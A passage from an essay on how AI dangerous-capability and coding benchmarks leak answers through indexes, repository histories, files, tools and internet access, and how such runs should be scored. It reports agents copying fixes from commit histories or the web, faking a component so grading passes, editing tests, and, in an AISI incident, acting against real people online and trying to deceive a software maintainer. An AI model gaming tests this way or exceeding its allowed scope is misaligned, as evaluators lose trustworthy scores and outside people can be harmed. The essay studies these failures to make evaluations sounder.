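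Neither study used a dangerous-capability test, but the same thing could easily happen in one. WMDP-Bio is public, so an agent with live search might find it, just as these agents found medical exams. Keeping the questions private leaves no copies to find, though an agent can still find the paper a question was based on.

### A fixed index can leak too

An evaluator can avoid some of these surprises by replacing the web with a fixed collection of documents. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, a closed collection that every agent searches under the same conditions. A fixed collection makes results easier to repeat, but the evaluator still has to know what it contains. One commercial agent, Valyu, appeared to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It had no leaks on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed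 abstracts.

It is debatable whether all of that 78% deserves the name. PubMedQA in its original form gives the model the abstract and asks it to interpret the findings, so a search that retrieves the abstract restores what the designers meant the model to have, though the same retrieval would spoil a test of what the model remembers.

*Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, with working code and an official analysis for each. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of the problems on its first attempt when it reasoned step by step. It solved 20.2% when the researchers also let it reflect on its attempts and gave it a retrieval index of solved problems. The gain of 11.5 percentage points comes from both techniques together, so we can't credit it all to the index.

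The solution to a related problem is a reasonable aid, because human contestants also learn from old problems. But a collection of solved problems may include the one under test. Unless the software removes that entry before searching, it will probably rank first, because its description matches the test problem most closely. The scaffold would then paste the complete solution into the context before the model had written anything. The model would not have searched for the answer or broken a rule, and a log of its tool calls would contain nothing suspicious.

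A shared scaffold would spread this kind of mistake to every model that uses it. *USACO Episodic + Semantic*, a page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard for AI agents, lists twelve models that ran with the same retrieval scaffold. If the index in such a scaffold included the current problem, all the scores could rise together and the ranking might still look plausible. Finding the leak would require checking the text the models were given, either by reading it or by using software to compare each retrieved passage with the reference solution and flag close matches.

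### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Reading every passage takes time, and it won't settle the cases in which a passage contains part of an answer. A comparison between models can help. Let S(m, c) be the score of model m under channel setting c. The gain from opening the index is then

G(m) = S(m, open) − S(m, closed)

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 questions, and one model is clearly stronger on other scientific tasks. The numbers below are invented. In one version of the example, the models gain different amounts, and in the other, both gain 40 points.

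| Version | Model | Index closed | Index open | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | strong | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Unequal gains | weak | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Equal gains | strong | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Equal gains | weak | 25 | 65 | 40 |

When the gains are unequal, the extra 30 points must come from something the strong model does with the documents, since both models had the same ones. It may write better queries, recognize the relevant page or combine several passages. This suggests the index revealed an ability the closed test missed. The closed scores were only five points apart, so an evaluator who had stopped there would have thought the models were about equally capable.

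Unequal gains don't rule out a leak. If the index contains an answer key under an obscure title, the strong model may be the only one to find it. Its 40 points would then reflect skill at searching, not the biological skill the questions were meant to measure. The weak model could also have failed for a trivial reason, such as formatting its search requests incorrectly, which METR would call a spurious failure. The evaluator should fix problems like this before comparing the gains.

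If the weaker model gains as much from the index as the stronger one, that suggests the index supplied most of the capability. An answer key would produce this pattern, but so would a clear manual that any competent reader could follow. If an attacker could get the same manual, the result would still matter for safety. Both models may also have the ability the task requires, and be labeled "strong" and "weak" because they differ in something else, such as mathematics. Equal gains therefore don't prove that the documents contain the answers, but they are a reason to check.

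A high starting score also limits how much gain a test can show. If the strong model had started at 90, it could have gained at most 10 points, and a weak model that rose from 25 to 65 would seem to have benefited more. Gemini's two-point gain on the medical questions is an example, because its score had little room to rise. The evaluator needs a test on which neither model can answer most of the questions without the index.

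If the four runs are treated as independent, with 100 questions each, the margin of error on the difference between the two gains is about 18 points either way. A 30-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a 10-point difference easily could be.

O'Brien and colleagues compared models with the same design and roughly the same general ability but different knowledge. The filtered models started lower and ended close to the baseline, so they gained more from the abstracts than the unfiltered model did. This pattern is consistent with the abstracts supplying knowledge the filtered models lacked. A strong and a weak model from different companies usually differ in both knowledge and skill, which makes their gains harder to interpret.

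The best follow-up is to change the documents but not the model, as Han and colleagues did when they blocked Hugging Face. Suppose both models gain 40 points, and the evaluator then removes every passage that states an answer outright. If the scores drop to 33 and 27, nearly all of the gain came from leaked answers. If they stay at 68 and 62, the models were mostly working from the remaining material. An evaluator could also put the right passage directly into the prompt, as in the open-book test. A model that fails with its own searches but succeeds with the passage has trouble finding information, and a better search tool might soon fix that.

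### What does the model add for someone who can already search?

None of these comparisons includes a person. An index may supply every answer on a test, but if it consists of public web pages, an attacker could read them without the model. Human uplift studies usually account for this by giving the control group internet access, which lets them measure the marginal contribution described in the last section.

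*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together resembled a workflow from virus research. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators who judged the outcomes did not know who was in which group.

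The main result was that 5.2% of people with language models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of people with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this too fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

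The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Only about four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models are also more than a year old.

In the March 2026 study mentioned in the last section, however, novices with models did far better on written tests than novices with only internet search. The two results are compatible if models are good at finding and explaining information but much less useful for hands-on work. A large gain on an open-book test may therefore be a poor predictor of success in a laboratory.

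An internet-only control group also works best when the model's documents come from the internet. Suppose a company gives its agent an index of licensed papers that the public can't read. A trial comparing people with this agent to people with ordinary search would measure the combined effect of the model and the papers. To separate the two, the researchers would need another group that can search the licensed papers without the model. If that group did as well as the people with the agent, most of the benefit would come from the papers, and restricting access to them would improve safety more than changing the model would.

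## Which files belong to the task and which leak the answer?

An evaluator builds a retrieval index on purpose, but many files in a test environment are by-products of setting it up. A copied software project can include a record of later changes to it, and installing a program can install a newer version than the test was designed for. The model may therefore be able to read files that the evaluator has never looked at.

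For each file, the evaluator can ask whether the setting that the test imitates would contain it and whether it gives away the answer.

| Kind of file | Would the real setting contain it? | Could it give away the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Task material, such as the program to attack | yes, if an attacker could get a copy | only through the analysis that the test measures |
| Installed software | yes, in the versions of the time | yes, if a newer version includes the repair |
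| Documentation | usually | rarely, unless it includes a worked solution |
| The model's own notes | yes | yes, if they survive from an earlier attempt |
| Version history | up to the moment the task begins | yes, if it runs past that moment |
| Scoring code and reference solutions | no | usually |

Installed software is the easiest of these to overlook. Jain's study from the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a model that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test environment had a version of jq released after the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The model inferred that the bug had already been fixed and started searching for the fix instead of working one out. The installed copy showed only that an answer existed, much like a search result that points to a benchmark without revealing its contents.

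### Histories that contain the fix

A code repository stores a project's files and a history of changes, each saved as a commit. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, takes 500 real bugs from open-source projects and gives the model each project as it stood before someone fixed the bug. If the history still includes the later commit with the fix, the model can find the answer there. SWE-bench Verified is not a dangerous-capability test, but a cyber test built on real software can leak answers in the same way, because a later commit may repair the flaw that the model is supposed to find.

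The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, confirms that the official environments for the benchmark did not properly delete the later commits. A model could therefore find the human fix in the project's history.

This changed some models' results far more often than others'. CAISI searched its logs on 498 of the tasks and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes viewed later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. As far as CAISI could tell, the leak changed none of those results, though its search tool may have missed cases. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% but got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. Removing that quarter leaves about 61%, which probably underestimates the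 model's ability, since it might have fixed some of those bugs without copying.

Training may explain part of the variation. A model trained on tasks whose histories contain the fix can learn to look there, because it is rewarded for passing the tests however it found the fix. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and reached about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The team found that the model was reading fixes in the history. Multi-SWE-bench had the same weakness, as did SWE-bench Multilingual to a lesser extent.

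Jain had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor judged that the model took the fix from the local history in 9% of runs and from the public web in 57%. When Cursor both sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the auditor caught every case, the history accounts for at most about 9 of those 14 points, and probably fewer. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, while Cursor's own model lost more than 20. Models also tried such shortcuts more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

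### Two ways to clean a history

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting how that research group runs the benchmark, describes removing only the commits made after each bug report. Cursor replaces the whole history with a single commit, which also removes the older changes. A programmer fixing the bug would have had those changes, which can show when a fault appeared or why somebody wrote a strange line of code. Epoch AI's method is therefore closer to the real setting, but it is easier to get wrong. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, removed other lines of development from its repositories but left labels that could still lead to the fix.

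*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a setup that shows the model a single commit. The setup moves the original history to a hidden folder in the same environment and restores it for grading. The model could still read the history unless something stops it from opening that folder, so moving the history out of the environment would be safer. CAIS warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive and that stronger models may find other ways around them.

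### When the answer has to be somewhere

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises from past competitions. In each one, the model has to break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called the flag. CAISI discovered that models had found a solution string accidentally included in a task's configuration file. CAISI does not report which models found it, how many times, or how much their scores changed, so the case can't support an estimate of how much such leaks inflate cyber scores.

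Leaks are harder to define in these exercises than in bug fixing, because the flag has to be somewhere and the model is supposed to look for it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines an incident at AISI, reproduces a prompt for a similar exercise that tells the model to look for hidden files and pay attention to file names. A model that follows this advice could open a misplaced configuration file before trying the intended attack, without breaking any rule.

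Automated reviewers have trouble with the same distinction. When CAISI used language models to search its transcripts for unintended solutions, they often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones, because designers hide flags in many different places. These reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. A file should therefore count as a leak if opening it lets the tested model skip the skill that the exercise measures, whether or not the file contains the flag.

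### What audits found in 2026

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for agents. One class, "answers shipped with the test", covers any reference solution the model can reach from its environment, whether in a local file or at a public URL. Many of the other flaws, such as scoring rules that accept wrong answers, don't involve leaked answers. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. This is strong evidence that the benchmarks could be exploited, but it doesn't show how often the models tested on them did so.

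Checking individual tasks takes a lot of work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had automated reviewers flag suspicious tasks and 23 software engineers check every flag, which took 404 hours. In 22 of the 731 tasks, the main defect was that the instructions gave away details of the tests or the solution. Some instructions described the reference solution file by file. Cleaning the filesystem wouldn't have fixed these tasks, because the leak was in the prompt. The engineers rejected 26 claims of leaked solutions, more than for any other kind of defect, so an evaluator who deleted everything that an automated reviewer flagged would probably remove a good deal of harmless material.

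### Files the model can change

A model can also raise its score without learning the answer if it has permission to write files and can alter the software that grades it. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its grader in the sandbox where the model had just worked. Dan and colleagues found that some models, unable to download a software component they needed, made a fake one outside the code they submitted. Their submissions passed with the fake in place but failed when the researchers graded the same code in a fresh copy of the environment.

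The shared sandbox also made some scores too low. In 44 runs, Claude Opus 5 or GLM-5.3 had edited a supporting file that the grader also had to change, so the grader couldn't apply its own version. The runs failed for this reason alone, and none of the failures recurred once the researchers repaired the grader. Separating the model's files from the grader's more fully can therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

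Some suspicious edits don't affect the result. CAISI found that o4-mini edited test files on SWE-bench Verified in eight instances, more than the other models, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. In a set of cyber exercises, some models weakened their local copy of the target program, presumably to make the real target easier to attack. This never worked because the real target ran on another machine. There is little reason to forbid edits to the local copy, since people who look for software vulnerabilities also need a copy they can change and run.

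### Notes that outlive the attempt

Notes that a model keeps within one attempt extend its working memory. A long task can produce more text than fits in the context, and a file lets the model record what it has tried and reread it later. The file contains only what the model has found or worked out during the attempt, so it adds no outside information, though it can preserve a leaked answer that the model has come across.

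Files that persist between attempts can carry an answer forward. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking exercise on a fresh attempt and tries it ten times. If the evaluator resets the environment each time, the expected number of successes is two. If the files persist, and the model saves the flag as soon as it finds it, every later attempt can copy the flag. Attempt k then succeeds if the model has solved the exercise at least once by that point, which has probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ. The expected number of successes over ten attempts is

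(1 − 0.8) + (1 − 0.8²) + … + (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 6.4

The average score rises from 20% to 64%, although the model is no better at hacking. The chance that it solves the exercise at least once is about 89% in both cases, because a saved flag can't help before the first success. The inflation therefore appears when an evaluator reports an average, but not when they report only whether the model ever succeeded.

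Files can also carry information from one exercise to another. A note on how to use a tool is ordinary learning, but a note containing a password that two exercises share is a leak. In both cases the score depends on the order of the exercises, so the evaluator should report the order or try several.

Resetting everything measures a newly started model, while keeping the files measures one with experience, which may be closer to what an attacker has after running the same agent for weeks. To measure the experienced model, an evaluator could let it build up notes on separate practice exercises, freeze those notes, and start every test attempt from the same copy. The difference between this score and the score without notes would show how much the experience helped.

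A similar arrangement would suit skill folders, which contain written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Wang and colleagues also packaged BenchJack as a skill, so a single set of instructions can give a coding agent an expert's whole method for finding flaws in benchmarks. An attacker might also have the help of procedures written from practice tasks, but procedures written after someone has looked at the test items may contain the answers.

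*CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of cyber agents that revise themselves as they work, checked for a related problem, in which the model remembers a flag from training. The researchers looked for successful runs in which the agent submitted a flag before it had done much with the target, or without any support in what it had seen. They found that agents generally spent many steps inspecting the target and running tools first. This check could miss a flag copied from a notes file, because the agent would have seen it there. For an agent with persistent memory, the reviewer also has to check whether the flag came from the target or from the notes.

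A reset works only if it covers every place where files can survive. CAIS ran each task in its own container and deleted the containers after every batch, partly to prevent contamination. Agents that run at the same time can still share information through another service. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in one incident.

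### Is everything mounted in scope?

A simple rule would be that anything the evaluator mounts is in scope. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether a model misbehaved, but unreliable for interpreting its score. Nobody has to guess what the evaluator intended, and the model isn't blamed for failing to recognize that a file is there by mistake. But copying the flag from the Cybench configuration file would count as successful hacking, and copying a later commit would count as fixing a bug.

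Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and remove everything that might help. Deleting the source code, the older history and the manual makes the exercise harder than the attack it imitates. CAISI warns that a test can understate a model's realistic ability if it rules out legitimate strategies, and it treats the target's source code as realistic material in some exercises. Jain likewise accepts that a project's history can be part of the task when the test is about using the context of a real codebase. In a dangerous-capability test, this mistake is arguably worse than a leak, because a company may release a model with too few protections after seeing a low score. A leak usually raises the score, which can lead to unnecessary restrictions.

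A better rule would be to keep a file if the setting being imitated would contain it and reading it doesn't bypass the skill being tested. These conditions conflict when a real attacker would have a file that contains the answer, such as a published account of the flaw. The evaluator then has to choose between testing a model's ability to find new flaws and its ability to use known ones, as with web search in Gekker and colleagues' cyber test.

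### Ruling on one exercise

In a hypothetical cyber exercise, a model plays an outsider with no account who attacks an open-source program for booking meeting rooms. The model works in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code, while the real target runs on a separate machine and holds the flag. The exercise is meant to measure whether the model can find an unpublished flaw and use it to get the flag.

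| File | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the booking program | keep | the attacker could download it |
| Manual and default settings | keep | both are public |
| History up to the date of the exercise | keep | it is public, and a careful attacker would read it |
| Later commits, including the repair | remove | they show the flaw that the model has to find |
| Installed copy of a newer release | replace with the older release | comparing it with the source code would reveal the repair |
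| Exercise configuration containing the flag | move out of the sandbox | the model could get the flag without an attack |
| Flag on the target machine | keep | reaching it proves that the attack worked |
| Scoring code and reference solution | keep on another machine | no attacker would have them, and the model could copy or alter them |
| Notes from the current attempt | keep | they serve as working memory |
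| Notes from earlier attempts | delete | they may contain the flag |
| Skill folder | keep a frozen copy that predates the exercise | an attacker could have general procedures, but not ones written for this test |

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a fictional benchmark with a similar division. The model can read, compile and run flawed programs inside containers, and the correct answers stay outside on the host machine.

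The hardest file to rule on would be an old commit in which a developer accidentally published a working password. It is older than the exercise, and a real attacker could find it, so it passes the test of realism and should be kept. But with the password, the model could get into the target without finding any flaw in the program. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can break into this system by any means, using the password is a real success, and the file should stay. For the exercise as described, the evaluator should change the password on the target and leave the commit alone. The history stays realistic, and a model that tries the old password still has to find the flaw.

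## What does a tool call let into the test?

In the booking-program exercise, the evaluator removed the later commits and the newer release so that the model couldn't read the repair. A model with a shell and an internet connection can download both. Cleaning the sandbox therefore protects the test only if the evaluator also controls what the model can fetch.

### Why one shell is many channels

Tools range from a calculator to a full desktop, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A calculator takes numbers and returns a number, so an evaluator can say in advance what it could add to the context. Nobody can do this for a shell, because it runs whatever command the model types, including programs the model has just written. CAISI notes that this flexibility lets models solve a task in many new ways that the evaluator did not intend.

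Allowing a tool call can give the model more access than the evaluator intended. To install a software package, for example, the model runs a package manager, a program that downloads the package from a server and unpacks it into a folder. The evaluator therefore has to let the sandbox connect to that server. The simplest way is to allow all outgoing connections, but every other program in the sandbox can then use them too. The model can read web pages, copy projects from GitHub (a site where programmers publish code and work on it together) or send data out.

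A stricter evaluator could allow connections only to the package server. This blocks most of the web, but the packages can still leak answers. If the task is to fix a bug in a published package, the newest version on the server probably contains the fix.

### What CAISI found in its logs

CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that models could install the software each task needed. When CAISI later searched the logs, it found that OpenAI's o3 had read newer versions of the code it was repairing, either by looking up the latest version on GitHub or by installing the latest release with a package manager and reading the source code. Blocking GitHub alone would have stopped the first method but not the second.

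Cybench had a similar problem, because contestants in the original competitions often post their solutions afterwards. Models used their shell and Python tools to find these solutions online, and in some cases copied the flag from them.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Solved by looking up the answer | No case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 exercises, number of attempts varied by model | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | Claude Opus 4; Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7; o4-mini; GPT-4o; DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528; QwQ |
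| SWE-bench Verified | 498 tasks, one attempt per model | o3: 2 | Claude Opus 4; GPT-5; o4-mini; DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Hamin and Edelman report these cases in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. If the 0.3% refers to the four cases in the table, CAISI searched roughly 1,300 Cybench attempts. The overall rate is a poor guide to the newer models because it includes many attempts by older models that never found an answer this way. If the eleven models in the table made equal numbers of attempts, GPT-5 made about 120 and solved 2.5% of them by lookup, which is still a small share but about eight times the overall rate.

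Both percentages are lower bounds. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models read each transcript and rated how confident they were that the tested model had cheated. CAISI reported a case if the average rating was at least 5 out of 10, and people checked every successful case it reported. Those checks remove false alarms but can't recover cases the reviewing models missed. CAISI therefore presents the figures as what its tool detected, not as firm claims about any model's behavior. It had also collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark, so the table doesn't fairly rank the models by how often they look up answers.

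The counts also don't show whether a model could have solved the same tasks without the lookup. Finding out would take a second run with the web blocked, like the one Han and colleagues did with search agents.

A connection can also let a model act in ways the evaluator didn't intend. In CVE-Bench, the model has to use a particular known flaw to cause a particular effect on a target server. In at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's private version, models caused the effect without using the flaw, for instance by overloading the server. This was far more common than looking up answers. Blocking the web wouldn't have prevented it, because the models needed the connection to the target to do the task.

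CAISI has since rewritten its CVE-Bench instructions. The old version prohibited looking up additional details of the flaw, which was broad enough to rule out reading the target's source code. The new version lets models download and inspect that code but prohibits looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code "through any tool". When a model has a shell, that wording works better than a ban on web search, because the model can reach web pages without a search tool.

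### How much do tools help when models use them as intended?

In an early measurement in 2024, METR tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as programming and question answering. It started with a simple scaffold that had a shell and Python, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, GPT-4 also generated eight possible actions at each step, and a second model, trained on human ratings, selected one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of error of 6 points on each figure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

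The simple version already had a shell, so METR measured the value of adding specialized tools to a general one, not the value of tools overall. The 8 points also include the effects of prompt changes and the second model's choices. For comparison, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised the success rate in the simple scaffold from 5% to 30%. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well, though it still expected considerable room for improvement. These were not dangerous-capability tests, and the models are now several generations old.

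*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 30 hazardous biological design tasks and compared their proposals with existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make anything. Each model first proposed designs without tools, then revised them over up to four rounds using specialized design software. The score is roughly how many standard deviations a model's preferred designs are above the average measured design, so picking at random would score about zero.

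The average score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them. The share of designs in the most hazardous tenth rose much less, from 21.4% to 23.5%. A test without tools would therefore have missed about a quarter of the average score the models reached with them.

The software may not account for the whole gain, because the models also had more rounds to improve their designs. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by giving models the same number of rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy for a reliable control. In the runs with tools, about 16% of the designs had no laboratory measurement, so the researchers estimated their effects with other software. If that software makes the same errors as the design tools, it would overestimate the designs those tools favored.

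In a test of breaking into computer networks, we would learn very little from a run without tools, since a model that can't send commands can't attack anything. It is more useful to compare different sets of tools, or different models with the same set. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the second kind of comparison. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated, well-defended company network, and started each model on a machine with standard security software. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

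Since the starting equipment was the same, the difference came mainly from the models. The successful ones built or repaired tools during the test, so a list of the tools a model has at the start can greatly understate what it has by the end. AISI intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. This made the network easier to attack than its design suggests, though the result is still strong evidence of skill.

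Tools don't always help. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied two agents that could process images and text, and found little evidence that tools consistently increased the number of tasks they could solve. The agents often called a tool on problems they could already solve without it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that some models answered fewer ordinary questions correctly when they had a tool they didn't need, even if they never called it. Other models were unaffected. The experiment offered only one tool in each of ten subjects, so its results may not apply to a shell. They are still a good reason to run a dangerous-capability test without the extra tools as well, since a model could score low with tools despite having knowledge it would have shown without them.

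### When the tool does the dangerous work

Some tools do the hardest part of the task. CAISI saw models use FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors, in exercises on breaking codes. Factoring a large number can be the difficult step in such an exercise, and the database may already have the answer. CAISI counts this as legitimate, which is reasonable if the test measures what an attacker could achieve with the model, because the attacker could use the database too. An exercise that allows the database would be a poor test of whether the model can factor numbers itself.

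Scientific software raises the same question. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) compared two language models with and without tools on harmless tasks. Without tools, the models made extreme errors when predicting numerical values, but were only somewhat worse at sorting items into categories than with them. The software was evidently doing much of the calculation in the numerical tasks. The models still had to use it properly, and how hard that is depends on the software.

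The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an earlier government test in which an Anthropic model with biology software matched, and sometimes exceeded, human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. This comparison measures the model and software together, and doesn't by itself show whether another model with the same software would have done as well.

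The problem is most severe when the tool is a second, stronger model, because the tested model could pass it the whole task and submit its answer. An evaluator can check for this by running the tested model without the tool, the tool without the tested model, and the two together. To run the tool alone, the evaluator can give a helper model the task directly. For scientific software, the evaluator can write a short script that runs it on each problem with standard settings, or have a weak model operate it.

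The three runs could come out in very different ways. These invented scores are out of 100 tasks:

| Which part does the work? | Tested model alone | Tool without the tested model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the tested model | 65 | 10 | 70 |
| Mostly the tool | 20 | 70 | 72 |
| The combination | 20 | 25 | 70 |

In the bottom row, the model alone solves 20 tasks and the tool alone solves 25, so working separately they would solve at most 45. At least 25 of the 70 successes therefore need both. The score belongs to the pair and can't be divided into a share for each, because adding the tool to the model raises it by 50 and adding the model to the tool raises it by 45, and those gains add up to 95, not 70.

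Comparing runs with and without a tool works only if each run has the same time and number of attempts. A model that solves 20 tasks on its first attempt might solve 40 with several attempts. If only the runs with the tool allowed several attempts, that gain would be wrongly attributed to the tool. The failed control in DRYLAB-Bench shows that a tool's effect can be hard to measure even when researchers plan for it.

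The evaluator can also keep the tool fixed and change the model, as with the strong and weak models that shared an index. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) compared six models using the same tool for reading sections of a patient's medical chart. Five gained between 2.5 and 20.3 percentage points over answering in a single step. The sixth gained nothing, although it retrieved the same information.

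A decision about release again depends on what people already have. Suppose the new model and a public design program together score 72, while a free model with the same program scores 70. The pair is dangerous, but releasing the new model adds little danger. If the free model scores only 25 with the program, the new model adds 47 points, and it would be wrong to dismiss that result because the program did the calculations. If a company builds the program into its own product, users get both at once, so the company should answer for the combined score.

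### Listed sites or the open internet?

After reviewing its logs, CAISI decided to run coding tests entirely offline, apparently because the risk of models finding someone else's fix outweighed the benefits of internet access. In its cyber tests, models may install packages and visit approved sites. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet in the logs, and models in the cyber tests also had other legitimate uses for it. CAISI plans to keep monitoring which sites models try to reach and to adjust the policy if it prevents realistic work.

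AISI made the opposite choice in a July 2026 cyber test. It gave the models internet access to match a capable human attacker and to let them download the tools they needed. The developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity were off.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

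Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or about 3%. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material it had left online. The open internet connected runs that AISI meant to keep separate, so we can't treat the 122 runs as independent trials.

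AISI says the agents were trying to complete the task, and it names several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it appear impossible to complete without going outside the scope. But agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

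The instructions were incomplete too. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had intended the internet access for downloading tools, but it also allowed almost everything else a person can do online, and those uses were undeclared.

The two reasons for allowing internet access require different amounts of it. A list of approved sites may be enough if the purpose is to let models download tools, but a short list is too restrictive if the purpose is to reproduce everything an attacker could look up. Neither purpose requires a model to contact real people who have not agreed to take part. An evaluator could measure how much a list affects scores by running the same exercise with the list and with open access. If the scores are similar, there is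 little reason to accept the extra risk of open access.

A list of approved sites controls where a model can go but not what it does there. GitHub is an obvious site to approve because it hosts many security tools, but o3 read newer code there in CAISI's test, and agents acted against a real project there in AISI's. Letting models download from GitHub but not post to it would have prevented the agents' actions, but o3 could still have read the newer code.

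AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, changed how it designs them, and was able to resume most of its testing by October 1. AISI's policy differs less from CAISI's than the July test suggests. AISI says its other tests already had detailed network controls, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

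Evaluators who choose a closed test also have to check that it is closed. In one set of exercises, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The name of a fictional target also matched a real website. OpenAI reported that a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

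OpenAI has tried a compromise, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an offline collection of saved web pages that agents can browse without touching live sites. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. With a collection like this, a cyber agent could read manuals and published research but couldn't message a maintainer or leave an account for another agent to find. Isolation still takes work, since OpenAI's test agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, though the company says it has fixed those flaws.

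Saved pages can leak answers, as any fixed index can. But before the test begins, an evaluator can search the pages for Cybench flags and delete any page that contains one, which nobody can do with the live web.

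## How should success by an undeclared channel be scored?

Searching saved pages for known answers catches only the leaks an evaluator thinks to look for. Some runs will still succeed by a route the test was not meant to allow, such as a web lookup or a leaked file, and the evaluator has to decide how to score them. In this section, an "out-of-scope success" means any such run, whether the rules forbade the route or didn't mention it.

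### Three conventions

An evaluator can count an out-of-scope success as a failure, discard the run, or count it as a success. If a model has L in-scope successes, X out-of-scope successes and F failures, its score is

- counted as failures: L / (L + X + F)
- discarded: L / (L + F)
- counted as successes: (L + X) / (L + X + F)

Suppose an evaluator runs two models 100 times each, with these invented results:

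| Model | In-scope successes | Out-of-scope successes | Failures | Score if counted as failures | Score if discarded | Score if counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48% | 49% | 50% |

With the models' behavior unchanged, Model B leads by 8 points under the first convention, but Model A leads by 1 point under the second and by 10 under the third.

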